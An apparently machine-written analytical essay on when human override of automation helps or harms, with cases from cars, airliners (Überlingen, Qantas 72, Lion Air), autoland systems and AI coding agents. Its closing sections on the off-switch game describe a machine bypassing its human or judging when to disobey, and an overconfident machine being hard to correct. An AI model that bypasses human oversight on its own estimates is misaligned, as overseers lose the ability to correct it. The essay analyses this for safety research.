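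A faster response can be a worse one. The Paris driver responded in less than half a second, because his foot was already on the accelerator, and his response was disastrous. A driver who takes three seconds to look up and check the mirrors may do much better, provided the danger is more than three seconds away. During each second of delay, a car travels 14 metres at 50 km/h and 33 metres at 120 km/h.

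BEA-TT uses the term "out of the loop" for a driver who has lost track of the situation but must still take back control. It also cites a Dutch Safety Board report that makes much the same point about cars as Bainbridge made about process plants, and adds that drivers must stay alert for times when the system intervenes wrongly.

A takeover-time experiment in which every trial ends with a failure or a takeover request can measure something close to r, but not s, because the automation is never right when the driver has to choose. A participant who grabbed the wheel whenever anything looked risky would score very well. To measure s, the researchers would have to include long stretches of correct but alarming driving, such as passing close to a parked van, and count the crashes or near-crashes that drivers cause by taking over.

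### Simulating a drive without the intervention

Developers of automated cars also get evidence from their test drivers. When a driver takes over, engineers use simulation to check whether the car would have crashed if left alone. They replay the recorded positions of everything around the car up to the moment of the takeover, then let the driving software continue. If the simulated car hits something, they count the takeover as a correction; otherwise, it was unnecessary, though usually harmless.

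Suppose a programme has 1,000 takeovers and 5 real crashes caused by the software in which the test driver did not step in. Simulating what would have happened without each takeover is the nearest that road testing comes to a record of each case with and without the override. The result depends on how the simulation treats other road users, who would have behaved differently if the car had carried on.

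| How simulated road users react | Takeovers that prevented a crash | Software errors in total | Errors corrected (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 15 | 67% |
| At average speed | 20 | 25 | 80% |
| Late | 40 | 45 | 89% |

Assuming slow reactions makes the software look worse and the test drivers look better. Both judgments depend on this assumption, and more miles of driving will not settle whether it is right. Developers can test it against real near-misses in which nobody took over, but those are likely to be milder than the cases that frightened a test driver into taking over.

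The method can also identify a harmful override if the test driver took over and crashed but the simulated car did not crash. It does not give s, because that also requires a count of the software's correct actions. The r it gives is for paid test drivers, who know that watching the road is their job. An owner on the way home from work, after months without a problem, will probably correct fewer errors, and any loss of practice would lower r further.

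### Owners who supervise and passengers who cannot

In a supervised system, the owner can override the automation. A driverless taxi without controls has no override, so its failure rate is the automation's error rate, a. To justify removing the driver, the new system must err less often than the supervised one fails with its owner's help.

Suppose a supervised system makes 1,000 errors in a million demands, and its owner corrects 90% of them but turns one correct action in 20,000 into a failure. About 150 failures remain. To match that, a driverless system would have to be almost seven times as reliable as the supervised system is without its owner. If the owner's attention slips and they correct only 60% of errors, about 450 failures remain, and the driverless system need only be a little more than twice as reliable. Inattentive owners therefore make a car without a steering wheel easier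 to justify, even if the technology has not improved.

Some services fall between the two. In mid-2026 Tesla's robotaxis in Austin still had human monitors in the front seat, according to SlashGear's *New Law Could Let Tesla Ship Cars With No Brake Pedals Installed* (2026), although in April the company had built its first production Cybercab, a model that will typically have no pedals or steering wheel. A paid monitor is closer to a test driver than to an owner, so the crash record of these cars is weak evidence of how they would perform without a monitor.

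American regulators are clearing the way for cars with no manual controls. On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed that only vehicles with manual controls should need a brake pedal, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Cars without a pedal would still have to stop within the existing distances. Comments closed on 27 July. Until the rules change, a manufacturer needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA's head has also said that the agency will "absolutely" consider letting cars omit the steering wheel, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026).

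One reason Mondaq gives for removing the pedal is that a passenger might press it, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the automation. Whether this is a good reason depends on the break-even condition. Suppose the driverless system errs 150 times in a million demands, and passengers with a pedal would correct 5% of its errors and spoil one correct action in 10,000. They would prevent 7 or 8 failures and cause about 100, but many of those 100 would only be needless stops. If every correction prevented a missed danger, and a missed danger did more than about 13 times the harm of a needless stop, the pedal would be worth keeping. Nobody has published how often passengers would correct errors or spoil correct actions, so the argument about interference is plausible but unproven.

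Emergency crews, as well as passengers, may need to move the car. DeMattia, in *Feds Are Looking to Remove a Major Roadblock for Driverless Robotaxis*, notes that NHTSA wants companies to stop their cars from blocking emergency crews, but that the agency also warns about the dangers of moving the cars by remote control. He argues that a steering wheel would solve the problem. A firefighter who finds a taxi blocking a fire-station exit can hardly be wrong that it should move, so this is one of the safest overrides. A control that only emergency crews can unlock would allow it without putting a steering wheel within a passenger's reach.

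### Comparing the crash records

Comparing the overall crash rates of supervised and driverless cars is misleading because they drive on different roads. Suppose a supervised system drives 80% of its miles on motorways, where it has 0.5 crashes per million miles, and the rest in cities, where it has 4. Its overall rate is 1.2. A driverless taxi that works only in cities and has 3 crashes per million miles has an overall rate two and a half times as high, even though it crashes less often in cities than the supervised car does.

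Exposure also differs in less obvious ways. Owners can switch a supervised system off in heavy rain and drive themselves, so its record may leave out the conditions it handles worst. A driverless service can avoid driving in the rain. If an owner takes over a second before an impact, analysts must also decide whether to attribute the crash to the person or the system. Counting it as manual driving makes the automation look safer than it is, but counting every such crash against the system hides those the owner caused by taking over.

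Reporting can distort the comparison just as much. PARTS left pedestrian crashes without injuries out of its main count because the police hear of too few of them. A company that runs its own taxis has recordings of every scrape, but private drivers may not report a scratched bumper. Analysts can reduce the bias by comparing only crashes serious enough to be reported in either case, and only on the same kinds of road. Such crashes are rare, so a small fleet may need years to collect enough of them, and its software will have changed by then.

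## Aircraft and trained pilots

An airline selects its pilots, trains them on each type of aircraft they fly and tests them regularly in simulators, so it knows far more about them than a carmaker knows about its customers. Airline pilots should therefore have the strongest case of any large group of users for being allowed to override a safety system. But simulator tests cover only the situations the examiners thought of, and aircraft makers disagree about how much power to override pilots should have.

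### Hard and soft limits in the air

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Flight envelope protection is software in these computers that keeps the aircraft within limits, such as those on speed and load. Its main purpose is to prevent stalls and damage to the airframe. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

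*Driving automation*, by Young, Stanton and Harris, contrasts Airbus's hard limits with the soft limits on the Boeing 777. Airbus's computers prevent the aircraft from stalling or exceeding 2.5 g, however far the pilot pulls back, even in an emergency. Airbus reasons that pilots can exceed a limit without meaning to and that the technology exists to stop them. On the 777, pilots can exceed a limit by applying more force than usual. Boeing regards automation as a tool and wants pilots to have the aircraft's full performance if they need it.

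There are emergencies that support hard limits, which pilots cannot override, and others that support soft limits, which they can. A pilot who panics at a collision warning may pull hard back without adding power, which would soon stall an unprotected aircraft. An Airbus automatically applies full thrust and climbs without stalling. Soft limits find support in a 1985 emergency, when a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost more than 30,000 feet in an uncontrolled dive after an engine failure. The crew recovered by exceeding the aircraft's limits, which damaged it badly but injured only a few people. Hard limits would have blocked that recovery, although Young and colleagues accept that they might also have prevented the dive. The case therefore supports soft limits mainly for situations in which the protection has already failed to keep the aircraft out of danger.

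How often an automated limit is wrong matters more than how vivid the examples are. The more rarely it is wrong, the more selective pilots have to be about overriding it, which is hard for someone who is startled and has seconds to decide.

### Counting crashes by manufacturer

Young and colleagues tried to compare the two philosophies by counting the crashes in which a modern Airbus or Boeing was lost over about 20 years. They classed a crash as related to automation if one direct cause was a mismatch between what the crew and the automation were doing.

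| Aircraft lost | Airbus | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Related to automation | 6 | 3 |
| Other causes | 6 | 10 |

They think the figures point to more human-performance problems with hard automation, but call the analysis coarse. It does not adjust for how many aircraft of each type there are or how often they fly, and short-range aircraft take off and land more often. The split could also be due to chance. If the manufacturer made no difference to the kind of crash, a split at least this unfavourable to Airbus would still occur about one time in six.

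More fundamentally, the count barely tests the two philosophies. Young and colleagues describe soft protection as a feature of the 777, but the three automation-related Boeing crashes involved two 757s and a 767. Among the six Airbus crashes, the clearest case of a limit overriding the pilots is a non-fatal heavy landing at Bilbao in 2001, when the protection prevented the crew from breaking off the approach. In several of the others, the crew misunderstood which mode the automation was in, which can also happen with soft limits.

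Comparing accident rates between generations of airliner would not isolate the effect of override, because newer airliners also have better engines, navigation and terrain warnings, and airlines have changed how they train crews.

### Two crews over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. At high altitude, TCAS alerts the crew to another aircraft about 48 seconds before the two would be closest. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the crew to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". TCAS does not move the controls, so it is a warning rather than a soft or hard protection.

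Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, on crossing courses. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air accident investigator.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
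| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

The Boeing's captain followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know what advisories TCAS had given. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found in a simulation that the first two advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The automation was therefore right, and the Tupolev crew's decision was a harmful override of the kind counted in s.

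Lack of experience does not explain it. The Tupolev's instructor, who was in command, had 8,500 flying hours, and the pilot at the controls had 12,070, slightly more than the Boeing's captain. Both held Russia's highest performance class and had attended a TCAS course. But the course included no simulator practice, because the simulators available to the crew did not have TCAS. The crew's manual also gave mixed guidance. It prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory but called air traffic control the basic means of avoiding collisions.

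The two crews also faced different situations. Only the Tupolev's crew had a conflicting instruction, and they were already starting to descend when the advisory came. BFU assumes that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The accident is poor evidence that the Boeing's captain was the more skilled pilot, because he did not face the same conflict.

The repeated instruction made matters worse because, according to BFU, it seemed to confirm that descending was correct. But it came from the same controller and contained no new evidence. This is the double counting described in the earlier examples with doctors and X-rays. The controller also said the other aircraft was on the right when it was on the left. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out twice that TCAS was saying "climb", but the instructor did not change his decision.

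### When only some crews obey

The break-even condition treats each user separately, but at Überlingen the result of one crew's choice depended on the other's. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS, and probably also if neither had. Each had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing's captain had also ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below him.

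An invented example shows how quickly the risk of collision can rise when a few crews disobey. Suppose TCAS issues advisories to both crews in 10,000 encounters. If both crews obey, one encounter in 1,000 still ends in a collision. If only one crew goes against its advisory, the two aircraft move in the same direction, and one encounter in ten ends in a collision. Crews decide independently. In the rare cases where both go against their advisories, the aircraft still move apart.

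| Share of crews who manoeuvre against the advisory | Encounters in which both aircraft go the same way | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 1% | 198 | 30 |
| 5% | 950 | 104 |

In this example, the 1% who disobey triple the number of collisions. Halving the risk that remains when both crews obey would reduce collisions only from about 30 to 25. Making the system cope better with disobedience would help more. If better software cut the risk when both aircraft go the same way from 10% to 3%, collisions would fall to about 16. Engineers had developed a change of this kind before Überlingen. According to BFU, the modified system would have reversed its first advisories, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversal.

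A crew that ignores an advisory and stays level is less dangerous than one that manoeuvres against it, because the other aircraft can still move away. A study that reported a single compliance rate would miss this difference. It would also fail to separate sensible refusals from mistakes, since an advisory to descend can be wrong for an aircraft close to the ground.

Law (2002), in *ACAS Bulletin 1*, describes seven encounters. In five, an inadequate response reduced safety, and in two, an accurate response greatly improved it. He chose them as lessons for crews, so they can't be used to estimate how often crews respond badly. In the first encounter, a controller gave an avoiding instruction opposite to the advisory. Law was preparing the bulletin when the same conflict between instruction and advisory arose over Überlingen.

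International rules at the time left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a traffic conflict. BFU recommended requiring them to follow an advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. It reasoned that a crew at that moment has no better basis for a decision. At Überlingen it was dark and the aircraft were closing at more than 360 metres a second, so the crews could not have avoided the collision by sight. Code7700, a pilot's website, reports that ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, now agrees that advisories take priority over controllers' instructions.

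This rule works like a hard limit, but it is written into the procedures rather than the controls, so pilots can still disobey it. On 10 June 2011, two aircraft passed each other near Bern 50 feet apart vertically and about 1.1 kilometres apart horizontally. One crew had followed TCAS at first and then the controller, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation reposted on a pilots' forum by Squawk7777 (2013).

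### A protection that acted on false data

The Tupolev's crew overrode a system that was right, but on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008, the automation was wrong. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of three units that supply flight data began to send brief false values, including for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Two minutes later, at 37,000 feet, the flight control computers pushed the nose down.

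The command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The computers pushed the nose down again less than three minutes later, though not as strongly.

The computers compared the three sensors. If one of the two they normally used differed sharply from the others, they used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This method worked very well except when false values arrived 1.2 seconds apart. The designers' reviews, simulations and tests had not found this weakness.

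The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. One event is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true frequency could plausibly be as high as one in 5 million hours. This rate also differs from the automation error rate, a, because it is measured per flight hour instead of per demand.

An override would have done little to prevent the injuries from the first push, because no crew could have recognised and cancelled it in time. If the pilots could have switched off the faulty function, they might have prevented the second push. The ATSB found the crew's response timely and appropriate, so their skill was not the problem. Airbus first issued procedures for crews who met the same fault, then redesigned the software so that it could not cause the same kind of accident. Correcting the automation prevents injuries from errors that develop too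 fast for even a perfect pilot to stop.

The case is also a weak argument for replacing hard limits with soft ones, because nobody died and the ATSB thought it very unlikely that the same flaw could have led to anything worse. If hard limits prevented even one fatal stall in those 28 million hours, that would outweigh the harm in this case, but a prevented accident produces no report to compare with this one.

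### One faulty sensor and two Lion Air crews

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had time to correct the automation. MCAS, a new function, moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down if the angle of attack seemed too high. In October 2018, a replacement angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read 21 degrees too high. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as one of the causes of the crash.

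On 28 October, the aircraft repeatedly pushed its nose down after leaving Denpasar. The crew worked through the checklist for a runaway stabilizer and switched off the electric trim, which moves the stabilizer. They then flew on to Jakarta, a decision that the Indonesian investigators, KNKT, called "highly unusual", according to FlightGlobal. The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. They did not switch off the trim, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

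Roger Cox, a retired American investigator, told Fortune (2018) that he "would be very interested in knowing why one crew was able to cope" and the next was not. The first crew knew about the sensor repair, and KNKT says this may have helped them. Each pilot in the second crew had more than 5,000 flying hours and had passed a proficiency check in the previous ten weeks, but neither the flight manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS.

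Boeing pointed out that a procedure for this kind of fault already existed and that the first crew had used it, Arab News reported. This proves that a crew could correct the error, but a safety assessment also depends on how many crews would. One success in two attempts is compatible with almost any r between 1% and 99%, even if the two crews were a random sample of pilots. Boeing in effect assumed a high r when it designed the aircraft. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, KNKT found Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. In the findings that AirInsight reproduces, KNKT adds that pilots had not practised the runaway-stabilizer procedure again when they moved to the new model, and that nothing in the cockpit linked the unexpected movement directly to that procedure. Even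 the successful crew took some time to recognise the problem.

### Overrides that have to succeed again and again

The captain of the second flight overrode MCAS by using a switch to trim the nose back up, but he had to do this each time MCAS moved the nose down. He did so 21 times in a little over five minutes, then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer trimmed for shorter periods, not enough to cancel the next nose-down movements, and the recording ended about a minute later.

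If a pilot has a 95% chance of countering each movement and the attempts are independent, the chance of countering 25 in a row is 28%. If the chance for each movement is 99%, it is 78%. Switching off the trim stops the movements with one action. A researcher who counted each movement as a demand would find a very high r for this crew until the last minute, but one who counted each flight as a demand would record a failure.

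Pulling on the control column was not enough either. The column moves the elevator, a smaller surface attached to the stabilizer, and according to the findings in AirInsight, the elevator could not make up for the stabilizer's accumulated movement. Boeing had assumed that it could. An Airbus A300 had crashed at Nagoya in 1994 after a similar struggle. According to Young and colleagues, the first officer had accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The pilots pushed the nose down to land, while the autopilot moved the stabilizer to raise it. The aircraft stalled and 264 people died. In both aircraft, the pilots could oppose the automation with one control while it kept using another, so their resistance delayed the failure but did not remove its cause.

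Few people outside the airline would have heard of the first Lion Air crew's success if the next flight had landed safely. The crew reported some of the faults after landing, but did not log that the stall warning had been on continuously or that they had used the runaway-stabilizer checklist. Cranfield University's summary lists this omission among the factors that contributed to the next flight's crash. If engineers had known about the warning and the checklist, they might have grounded the aircraft.

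Accident reports omit the errors that crews corrected, and counting those can change whether overrides appear to have prevented more accidents than they caused. Suppose an archive contains ten accidents in which nobody corrected the automation's error and ten that crews caused by overriding a correct action. If crews on other flights corrected five errors, r is 33% and overrides caused five more accidents than they prevented. If they corrected 1,000, r is 99% and overrides prevented 990 more accidents than they caused. The 20 accident reports would be the same in both cases, so distinguishing between them would require recordings of ordinary flights.

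### Landing systems for people who cannot fly

Some small aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot collapses. A passenger presses a button to start the safety system, which chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops the aircraft. The override is the control that switches the system off.

Whether this control prevents more crashes than it causes depends on who uses it. Suppose the system fails to land safely in 2% of emergencies. A passenger who switched it off and tried to land with help over the radio might succeed 20% of the time, while a healthy pilot might succeed 99% of the time. If each always took over, the passenger would raise the failure rate from 2% to 80%, and the pilot would lower it to 1%.

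| Per 1,000 emergencies | Passenger | Healthy pilot |
|---|---|---|
| System failures corrected | 4 | 19.8 |
| Safe landings spoiled | 784 | 9.8 |
| Break-even error rate | 80% | 1% |

The passenger does better to leave the system on unless it is almost certain to crash. The healthy pilot does slightly better by taking over, for example after a passenger has pressed the button by mistake. If the system improved until it failed in only 0.5% of emergencies, the pilot too would do better to leave it on.

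These rates are invented, and there is not yet enough data from real emergencies to replace them. The first use of such a system in a real emergency was reported only in December 2025, and a single safe landing is compatible with any failure rate up to about 95%. Until there are many more such uses, estimates will have to come from simulations and test flights, which include only the emergencies that engineers have thought of.

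The hardest user to design for is a pilot who is conscious but no longer fit to fly. A pilot short of oxygen can feel well and switch the system off, even though the same pilot would have been right to do so an hour earlier. The designer could require whoever presses the button to complete a short task before regaining control. This would stop some confused pilots and most passengers, but it would also delay a healthy pilot who notices, close to the ground, that the system is about to miss the runway.

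## AI systems whose error rate is unknown

Engineers who build a landing system for small aircraft at least know what task it will perform. An AI agent carries out tasks by running code, sending messages or using other software, and its maker cannot list in advance what users will ask for or which steps the agent will take. As a result, nobody knows how often the agent errs, and nobody can apply the break-even condition without that number. A test score helps only if the test tasks resemble the real ones and the system has not changed since the test.

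### What a record without failures proves

Suppose a new system has handled n independent demands without an error. If its error rate is a, the chance of such a record is (1 − a)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of a at which this chance drops to 5%. For small error rates, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. After 100 demands without an error, the system could still plausibly err 3% of the time.

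The number of failure-free demands needed to justify removing the override is about three times the ratio r/s, where r is the chance that the user corrects an error and s is the chance that the user spoils a correct action. Removing it therefore takes more evidence when users are good than when they are poor. If r = 0.8 and s = 0.002, for instance, the user is 400 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct action. The break-even error rate is then 1/401, or about 0.25%, and the upper bound on the system's error rate falls to that level after roughly 1,200 failure-free demands. If an error does ten times the harm of a spoiled action, the requirement rises to about 12,000 demands.

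A single failure during the test raises the number of demands required from 1,200 to about 1,900. A system that errs once in 1,000 demands has an error rate well below break-even, but only a 30% chance of completing 1,200 demands without a failure. A designer who requires this test will therefore keep the override on some systems that would be safer without it.

Someone also has to notice the failures. If inspectors find only half of them, the company needs 2,400 demands instead of 1,200. Errors that users corrected still count as machine errors. If the record contains no errors, users had nothing to correct, so the record provides no information about r. To measure r on a very reliable system, a company has to plant errors.

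### Updates, new conditions and shared faults

If a company updates its system every month and observes 500 demands between updates, no version reaches 1,200 demands. The company can argue that the new version is much like the old one, but Boeing could have said the same about the 737 MAX before MCAS. AI products change even faster. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the company's coding agent, Claude Code, with a rival from OpenAI, and notes that OpenAI had released a new version of its safety check the week before, which could change the results.

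A system's good record may not hold in new conditions, even if its software stays the same. Suppose a system never errs in familiar conditions but errs on 10% of demands in unfamiliar ones, and 5% of its demands will be unfamiliar. Its overall error rate is 0.5%, twice the break-even rate in the example. A trial of 1,200 demands in familiar conditions would show no errors. If the 1,200 demands came from the real mixture, about 60 would be unfamiliar, and the chance of seeing no errors would be about one in 500.

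A fault that makes every copy of the software fail at once is harder to find than one that causes failures at random. Suppose 10,000 cars run the same program and each meets one demand a week. A fault that occurs at random on one demand in 1,000 causes about 10 failures a week, so engineers soon hear of it. Suppose instead that the fault depends on something the cars share, such as a map update, and makes all of them fail in one week out of 1,000. The average error rate is still 0.1%, but the fleet has an 82% chance of running for 200 weeks without a failure. Those weeks count as only 200 independent observations, so the upper bound on the error rate is 1.5%. An analyst who treated all 2 million demands as independent would put the bound at 0.00015%.

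### Override as insurance

Drivers differ, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake in the same week. This is the best reason to keep an override that does slight harm on average. Suppose that, in an ordinary year, a fleet's override causes 100 more failures than it prevents. Once in 200 years, a shared fault would cause 10,000 failures if nobody could intervene, and users with an override would prevent 80% of them. Averaged over 200 years, that is 40 failures prevented a year, fewer than the 100 the override adds. But the override cuts failures in the worst year from 10,000 to about 2,100.

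Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse failures are when many happen at once. Ten thousand crashes in one week could fill every hospital in a region, and people would die of injuries they would have survived in an ordinary week. In this example, the override is worth keeping if a failure in the bad year is at least 2.5 times as bad as an ordinary one.

Manufacturers can also use overrides as an early warning of faults. If drivers in ten cars cancel the same odd braking on the morning after an update, the manufacturer can withdraw the update before it affects most of the fleet.

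Another argument for keeping human override is that a company can go on measuring r and s and remove the override later, while a company that sells cars without steering wheels cannot easily put them back. This argument is weaker for software agents, whose makers can restore a permission prompt overnight, though users who have gone a year without checking anything may be out of practice.

A company could get much of the same protection by giving a stop control to a few trained staff instead of every user. They could halt the whole fleet when a shared fault appears, and thousands of owners would not be interfering with correct actions in the meantime. This would suit faults that last for hours, but it would not help in the first seconds of a fault or if stopping the fleet were itself dangerous.

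### When users cannot recognise the failure

Human override protects against an AI system's failures only if users recognise them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether users do so with 36 people who each completed six programming tasks using an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it contained a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the rest, it contained a defect that the checks did not catch.

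Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running an example or asking the agent to check its own work. But only 35 cases produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those the participant saw the evidence but did not realize what it meant. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Testing it with cancelled charges would not reveal the error, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would.

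Participants' confidence did not show whether they had missed a defect, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the silent defects they missed. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it is worrying if people are relied on to catch a fault that may follow years of correct operation.

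The table shows what the earlier insurance is worth at different values of r.

| Share of failures that users would correct | Failures in the worst year | Override worth keeping if a failure in that year counts for |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,100 | 2.5 ordinary failures |
| 40% | 6,100 | 5 ordinary failures |
| 10% | 9,100 | 20 ordinary failures |

The reply weakens the case for insurance but does not defeat it. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so the protection is worth much more with skilled users. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their results. Many shared faults are also obvious, such as a fleet of cars stopping in the middle of the road.

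### The off-switch game

So far the designer has decided whether to allow an override. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the machine decides. The paper examines when a machine that aims to do what its user wants would have a reason to leave its off switch working.

The machine is considering an action whose value to the human may be positive or negative. It does not know the value, although it has a belief about how likely each possibility is. The human knows the value but cannot simply write it into the program. The machine moves first and has three choices:

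- It can act at once, bypassing the human.
- It can switch itself off, which has a value of zero.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and letting the human allow it or press the switch.

A rational human allows the action exactly when its value is positive. Deferring to that human keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero, so it is never worse than acting or stopping. If the machine assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes, deferring is strictly better. The machine has a reason to defer even if it isn't built to obey, because the human's decision provides information about the action's value.

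Deferring to an error-prone human can make outcomes worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch. As an invented example, suppose a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 50, and the human stops a share r of bad actions and wrongly stops a share s of good ones.

| Expected value | Action is bad 10% of the time | Action is bad 30% of the time |
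|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 4 | −8 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational human | 9 | 7 |
| Defer to a human with r = 0.6 and s = 0.2 | 5.2 | −0.4 |
| Defer to a human with r = 0.3 and s = 0.4 | 1.9 | −6.3 |

In the first column, the machine should defer to the better of the two error-prone humans and ignore the other. This follows from the same break-even condition that applies to a driver who can overrule a car. Let a be the probability that the action is bad, H the loss if a bad action goes ahead, and K the gain forgone if the human stops a good one. If the human stops a bad action with probability r and a good one with probability s, deferring beats acting when arH > (1 − a)sK. With these figures, the human has to be at least 1.8 times as likely to stop a bad action as a good one.

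The second column shows a case the earlier condition leaves out, where bad actions are common enough that the alternative to asking is to do nothing. Even the better of the two error-prone humans lets through too many bad actions, so the machine does best to switch itself off without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out a case in which the machine's belief follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the human errs mostly when little is at stake. The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two choices is

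σ² × (how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value) − |μ| × (probability that the human reverses the machine's best guess).

The second term is what the machine would lose if the human pressed the switch at random. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty, so a more uncertain machine has more reason to keep the switch. A machine that is certain has no reason to keep it unless the human is perfect. In the simpler notation, a is zero when the machine is certain, so deferring is worse than not deferring whenever s is above zero.

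### When the machine misjudges itself

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes two convenient assumptions, the bell curve and the particular pattern of human error. It treats an error-prone human as a rational one who, with some probability, has the opposite preferences, so its analysis covers any belief and any pattern of mistakes. The machine's best choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it is not, and the chances that the human decides correctly when the action is good and when it is not. These are the quantities a designer needs, written here as 1 − a, K, H, 1 − s and r.

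Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) extended this argument in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* They compared a robot that carries out each order literally with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants and acts on that inference. If the person sometimes gives mistaken orders, the second robot can do better, though it will sometimes disobey. But it does worse if it has the wrong model of what the person cares about or how rational the person is. They suggest that robots should judge when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

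This caution is well founded, because the machine calculates with its own estimates, which can be wrong. Suppose the true chance of a bad action in the example is 10%, but the machine estimates it at 1%. It calculates that deferring to the better human would lose 1.7, so it acts, when deferring would actually have gained 1.2. The machine will also act without asking if it underrates the human, for example by estimating that this person wrongly stops 40% of good actions when the true figure is 20%.

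Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise the problem and warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct while an underconfident one will be ineffective. But tuning the machine's confidence may not be enough, because a flaw that makes it choose bad actions may also make it rate those actions highly. It would then bypass the human just when the human is most useful. This is a reason to let someone with independent evidence decide whether the switch stays enabled. That decision would still be hard, because the designer may have only a failure-free record to go on.

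### What developers observe about their users

Companies that run AI agents can record how people oversee those agents on a larger scale than any carmaker can record how people oversee its cars. Much of the published data comes from Anthropic, which benefits if customers let its agent run unattended.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure exceeded 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have stopped approving each step and now watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, but someone who no longer gets approval prompts can only object by interrupting, so the higher rate need not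 mean closer attention. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were made because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

When Claude Code asks for approval, users grant it 97% of the time. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they do not approve everything by habit. But the 97% approval rate is not enough to determine r or s, as three hypothetical groups of users illustrate.

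| Per 10,000 requests | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Dangerous requests rejected | 300 | 100 | 3 |
| Safe requests rejected | 0 | 200 | 297 |
| r | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| s | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% | 97% |

A rising approval rate does not show that users' trust is growing, since repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Approval prompts may also tell users too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

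To measure r, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The off-switch game covers only a single question, so it leaves out this decline as requests accumulate. The result is also hard to reconcile with the game's assumption that people err mainly when little is at stake, although the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose.

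An automated check called auto mode, which blocks actions it judges too risky, stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used this result to justify making auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the testers or the check would block safe ones.

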